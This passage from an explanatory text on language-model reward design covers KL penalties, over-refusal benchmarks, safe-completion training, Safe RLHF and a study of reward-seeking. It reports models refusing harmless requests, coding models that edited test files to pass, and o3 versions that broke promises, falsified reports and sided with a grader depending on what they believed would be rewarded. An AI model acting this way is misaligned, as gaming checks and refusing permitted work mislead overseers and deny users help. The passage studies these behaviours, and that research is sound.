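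Developers accept these drawbacks partly to protect against errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that how much protection they get depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose one in a million of the reference model's answers mistakenly scores 1,000 and the rest score about 0. A model that learns to give such answers 1% of the time raises its average reward to 10, though its answers are no better than before. Its KL divergence is only about 0.08, so with β = 1 the penalty hardly matters. If extreme errors are much rarer than this (a "light-tailed" distribution), the penalty can outweigh the gain from seeking them out. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured were consistent with light-tailed errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

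Staying close to the reference model may also prevent forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the divergence between a trained model and its base model on a new task predicts how much of its earlier ability the trained model loses.

A third benefit is variety. If a checker gives 1 for any correct answer and 0 for the rest, a model that always repeats one correct answer scores as well as a model that gives many. Among policies that always answer correctly, the penalty favours the one that keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for correct answers. But a real network usually can't represent that policy exactly, and Dymetman argues that lowering β then pushes the network towards a few answers.

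How much the penalty hurts performance varies a lot between tasks. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares it with a method that replays correct solutions found earlier in training. On a task called PantryPlan, a small model gave more varied answers with β = 0.3 than with replay, and found a correct answer within eight tries 82.5% of the time, against 79.7% with replay. On another task, MathIR, the same β gave a success rate of 20.7%, against 81.6% with replay.

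Many developers of reasoning models have therefore weakened or dropped the penalty. *SAGE* (2026) lists several training recipes that do this, and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets β to zero, citing recent practice. Supporters of dropping the penalty argue that it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

The formula for π* can also be read as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. So the penalty changes the reward and also uses prior knowledge, much as potential-based shaping is equivalent to a first guess at the Q-values. The reference model learned this knowledge from text and demonstrations, and nobody had to write it out as rules.

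### Why models refuse harmless requests

A penalty for harmful answers is more targeted, but its effects can spread too. Suppose a useful answer earns 1, a harmful one costs C, and a refusal earns 0. If an answer turns out to be harmful with probability q, its expected reward is

(1 − q) − qC

This is negative when q is greater than 1/(1 + C), so the model refuses once the chance of harm exceeds 10% if C is 9, or 1% if C is 99. Suppose 2% of the people who ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix want to hurt somebody. The model answers everyone if C is 9, but if C is 99 it refuses everyone, including the 98% who want to avoid an accident.

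Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, though it isn't always a mistake. If the harm from one bad answer really outweighs the benefit of 99 good ones, the model should refuse a request when there is a 2% chance that answering it would cause that harm. Over-refusal is a mistake when the penalty overstates the harm or the model overestimates its probability.

Models have overestimated the danger of some requests. XSTest, the first benchmark for over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts and showed that models refused plainly safe requests that looked like unsafe ones on the surface. A later benchmark, OR-Bench, found that among 32 models, the safer ones tended to over-refuse more.

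Current models do much better on the old tests. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), they refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest's prompts, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests designed to be harder to recognise as harmless.

Some of this over-refusal comes from a separate classifier, a kind of shield that some providers run to block requests before or while the model answers. On the hard version of OR-Bench, the classifier for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 blocked 17.4% of prompts, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal therefore came from the classifier, and retraining the model with a smaller penalty would not have removed that share.

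Developers sometimes choose to block more than necessary. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model is better at cyberattacks, and accepted that its classifiers would keep blocking some harmless uses. Training can produce a similar trade-off. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cyber-related coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses harmless requests more often.

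However, a model that refuses more isn't necessarily better at recognising danger. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design. Each set of three prompts asked for the same kind of work on a harmless protein, a borderline one, and one that could be misused, such as a toxin. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 best distinguished the harmless proteins from the dangerous ones, but had only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 was 65% worse than its predecessors at telling the two apart, and no better at detecting the dangerous ones.

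The official risk classifications of these proteins are only a rough guide to what a model should refuse, since scientists have good reasons to study toxins. But the results suggest that much over-refusal does not improve safety.

### Rewarding the best safe answer

A model that must either answer fully or refuse can't give many useful answers in between. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes safe-completions, OpenAI's method for training models to give such answers.

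Their main example is a pair of prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrogen, a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3, which had learned to refuse harmful requests, fully answered the more technical prompt but refused the other, which began by asking how to light a pyrogen at a distance. The answers would have been equally dangerous, but o3 had learned to judge requests by their apparent intent.

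Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. One reward model scores its helpfulness h between 0 and 1, another scores its safety s between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h × s

A response that clearly or severely violates the safety policy has s = 0, so its reward is zero however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward because it isn't helpful. The model can get more reward by explaining why it can't help and suggesting a safe alternative, or by giving general information without the dangerous details.

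This removes the need to choose C, but it also limits how strongly the reward can discourage a disaster. No answer can earn less than zero, so a disastrous answer can score the same as a useless one. Suppose a full answer has h = 1 and a chance q of being scored as a clear violation, while a safe alternative earns 0.6. The full answer earns 1 − q on average, so the model should choose it unless q is above 40%. To make the model avoid the full answer when q is above 10%, as a penalty of 9 did, the alternative would have to earn 0.9. For a threshold of 1%, it would have to earn 0.99. The method therefore works best when good alternatives exist and the model can tell whether an answer breaks the policy.

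In practice it seems to work well. Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Comparison | Answers rated safe: refusal training | Answers rated safe: safe-completions | More helpful: refusal training | More helpful: safe-completions |
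|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining mistakes were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological threats, automated graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. But GPT-5 was more capable in many ways, so its safety training may not explain the whole difference. In the controlled experiment, safe-completions matched refusal training on safety for these prompts and raised helpfulness by about half a point on a four-point scale.

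In the controlled experiment, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point. Part of this gain reflects more polite and informative refusals, because the scale gave bare refusals the lowest mark. The new method was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor.

Some later methods are more cautious. For example, *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the existing boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse, and is designed only to make refusals more constructive.

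### Experts write the rules

The safety score depends on a written policy. OpenAI's policies cover categories such as illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and private information, and state which answers are unacceptable in each. The model learns a policy as follows:

1. The developers attach the policy to a prompt and tell a reasoning model to consult it.
2. They record the model's reasoning and answer, and a second model that has the policy filters out unsafe answers.
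3. They train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the original prompt, without the policy attached.
4. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model using the reward.

The first three steps come from an earlier OpenAI method called deliberative alignment. They resemble learning from demonstrations, except that the experts write principles and a model produces the demonstrations.

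Rule-based rewards, another OpenAI method, put expert knowledge into the reward more directly. Developers break a policy into clauses and score each answer against them. For a request the model should decline, the clauses might require that the answer decline, give a short reason and not insult the user. This gives the model more specific feedback than a single overall preference.

In both methods, expert knowledge reaches the model at least partly through the reward. Lipton and colleagues' trade-off assumes that expert methods leave the objective unchanged, but here changing the written rules changes the objective. Relying on experts therefore no longer avoids changing the reward, and a badly written rule can distort answers to harmless questions just as a badly chosen penalty can.

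OpenAI's old policy on illicit behaviour had this effect. It required models to refuse any prompt that asked for "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, or that too closely resembled such a request. Under the new policy, the decision depends on whether an answer would make harm materially easier. A model may now describe car thieves' common methods in general terms, but not give a detailed procedure. If the user openly states an intention to do harm, the model should refuse to give even the general description.

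The writers of such a policy don't have to anticipate every dangerous answer, because the model can apply a principle to cases they never considered. This is an advantage over a shield built from an exact model of the environment. In 2024, Wachi and colleagues expected constraints in ordinary language to be promising for a similar reason, which is that people can state what they know without a formal language. But the writers still have to know which kinds of harm matter, and the model has to interpret their words as intended.

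### A limit on harm

Developers can also set a limit on harm and let an algorithm find the penalty. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge the helpfulness and harmlessness of answers separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. They then trained the language model to maximise reward subject to a limit on average cost, using a Lagrange multiplier to adjust the weight of the penalty during training.

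Separating the questions about helpfulness and safety made them easier to answer. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on Dai and colleagues' test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and the model became more helpful. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers added new prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, so the constraint alone doesn't account for the improvement.

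To compare the constraint with fixed penalties, the researchers trained models with weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 on the cost. GPT-4 judged the answers. Models trained with the two lowest weights weren't harmless enough, and those trained with the three highest weren't helpful enough. Weights of 1 and 2 produced better results, but still worse than those from the adjusted multiplier.

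Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, the boundary between harmless and harmful. They couldn't enforce this, so they limited the average instead. If nine harmless answers each have a cost of −1, a harmful one with a cost of 9 still leaves the average at zero. They could tighten the limit, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method has no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet it, and proposes a version that has one.

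The limit is also only as reliable as the cost model. The version that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified about 86% of answers correctly as safe or unsafe. The constraint is used alongside the reference-model penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) defines the training objective as maximising reward minus that penalty, within the limit on cost.

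### Harms outside the rules

Dai and colleagues' annotators labelled an answer safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. An answer that was harmful in some other way would be labelled safe, and the cost model would learn to treat it as safe. The annotators also judged one question and answer at a time, so they could not mark harm that builds up over a long conversation in which each message looks harmless.

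Deliberate attacks on the model uncovered some of what the original prompts had missed. Researchers studied the attacks that worked and added similar prompts to the training data. But attackers find new ways of causing harm more readily than new kinds of harm, because they too need some idea of what they are looking for.

Knowing about a harm in advance isn't enough to prevent it. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rarely refused requests they should have answered in the areas its usage policy covers, but that they handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm, a known danger, worse than earlier models did. Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by changing the instructions that its chat service gives the model before each conversation. Developers need to test for old harms as well as new ones, because a rule that worked for one model may work less well for the next.

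Rewards for finishing a task can leave out harms too. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding problems and rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both learned to edit the test files. Redwood wanted cheating models for experiments, but a developer who forgot to protect the test files would get the same result.

### Models that side with the grader

A model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards, and do that instead of what its developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. It looks the same as following the developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so they measure it by changing what a model believes about its grader.

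The researchers make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learns that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer another. The other copy learns the reverse. If both copies write code in the style the grader supposedly prefers, the model is putting the grader's preference above the users'. The documents have to give the grader and users different preferences, because a model trained only on the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

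Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a training run that had no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their preferences among the other three changed comparatively little.

In another test, described in their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. The documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the other way round. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

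| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a reward for honesty would appear to work very well on it. But its honesty depended much more on that belief than the early version's did, and might disappear if the model concluded that nobody was grading it. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report.

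Results from Redwood's cheating models support the idea that rewarding unintended behaviour makes models favour the grader more. In one test of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15.

The o3 results come from a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and the increase was less clear on two of the four main coding tests. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in nearly every case, but on three of four tests it suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. These results don't show how a finished model with safety training would behave. There are signs of the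 same tendency in another model, though. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found traces of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never brought it up.

Penalties for the delivery robot didn't have this difficulty. The robot loses reward when it falls, whatever it believes, and a bigger penalty makes it more careful on the stairs. With a language model, a bigger penalty for broken promises might make the model value honesty, or might only make it more careful when it expects a grader to notice. Both would earn the same reward in training. Penalizing the misbehaviour that developers detect can even make the rest harder to detect. The agents that stayed safe only while an override was running had a similar problem, but experimenters could expose it by switching the override off. A language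 model that suspects a test can behave as if the grader were still there. Such suspicion is one reason Højmark and colleagues teach a model about the grader's preferences through training instead of stating them in the prompt. A model that read them in the prompt might recognise a test and do what it thought the evaluator wanted, or might not believe them.
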